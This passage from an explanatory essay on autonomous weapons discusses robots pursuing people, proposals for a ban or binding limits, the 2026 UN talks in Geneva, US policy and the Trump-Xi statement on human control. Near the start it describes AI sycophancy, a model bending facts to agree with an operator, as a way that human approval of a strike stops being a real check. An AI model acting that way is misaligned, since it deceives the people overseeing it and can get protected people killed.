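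Both tendencies could be real. The leadership might keep control over when a war starts and which areas to attack, while letting machines choose individual targets within those limits. A robot would then decide whether to attack a person running from it, even in a highly centralized army.

Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person approving gets bad information. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* called AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to bend facts to suit their users, a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). An operator who already suspects that the man at the depot is a saboteur might ask the system whether the man is armed. If the system tends to agree with its user, the operator's approval adds no real check.

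### A ban, binding limits or existing law

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, as well as systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The case for a ban is especially strong for robots that pursue people. Such a robot would have to judge from context whether someone is surrendering, badly hurt or simply terrified, and if it gets that wrong, it kills a person whom the law protects. A ban on targeting people would still allow machines to fight machines, so Beihang's hawk drones, for example, could keep intercepting other drones as long as nobody was aboard.

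In 1995 the CCW's members also set a precedent by banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. But such a laser is a distinct device, while a software update could let a robot wolf that had needed approval for every shot start shooting on its own. Inspectors would find it very hard to tell the two versions apart. A country that expects heavy jamming would also be tempted to keep the autonomous version in reserve.

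Binding limits would allow more weapons than a total ban but restrict how armies use them. A treaty could confine an autonomous weapon to a certain area and period, restrict the types of target, and require that a person be able to stop it. For pursuit, a useful rule would let a robot follow someone after losing contact but not fire until contact returns. Supporters can argue that armies are more likely to accept such limits than a total ban, because they could keep defenses that have to react faster than people can. The weakness of this approach is that "human control" could mean approving each shot or merely switching the robot on, and governments that want fewer restrictions will prefer the second meaning.

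Others think existing law is enough. The rules protecting civilians and people who surrender apply to every attack, whatever the weapon, and a commander who releases a machine that can't follow them is already breaking the law. Additional Protocol I also requires its members to check whether new weapons would be lawful. A new treaty might bind only the countries that were already careful, and any definition of autonomy could soon be out of date. Some roboticists add that machines could eventually follow the rules better than frightened, exhausted soldiers do.

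This argument is correct that existing law applies to such robots. That law prohibits shooting a surrendering soldier, but it doesn't specify how reliably a robot must recognize surrender or what it must do when its radio fails. Each country checks its own weapons, usually in secret. Kania found in 2020 that the PLA had published nothing about how it tests such systems. It can also be difficult to hold anyone responsible for a killing that the commander didn't intend and no programmer foresaw.

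### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. On November 21 they decided to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not agree to start negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Each of the 128 parties can veto any decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of negotiations. Supporters of a treaty first stopped demanding a "protocol", the CCW's word for a binding set of rules, and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. Around 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both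 were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the outcome was softened and that the obstruction came largely from Russia.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report, lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. China risked little by supporting one while Russia was blocking it, and could still argue for its narrow definition later. Even so, its public position was closer to that of the treaty's supporters than the American one was. According to Edwards, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against. Those against include Russia, the United States and Israel, so a treaty negotiated outside the CCW might get many signatures and still not cover some of the most important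 armies.

US policy is more detailed than China's but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Its 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean a person must approve each shot. Many such weapons must also pass a review by senior officials. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare.

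Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva talks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The broad version would cover a robot wolf chasing one man away from a depot, but the narrow version probably wouldn't, because nobody would call that a major military operation.
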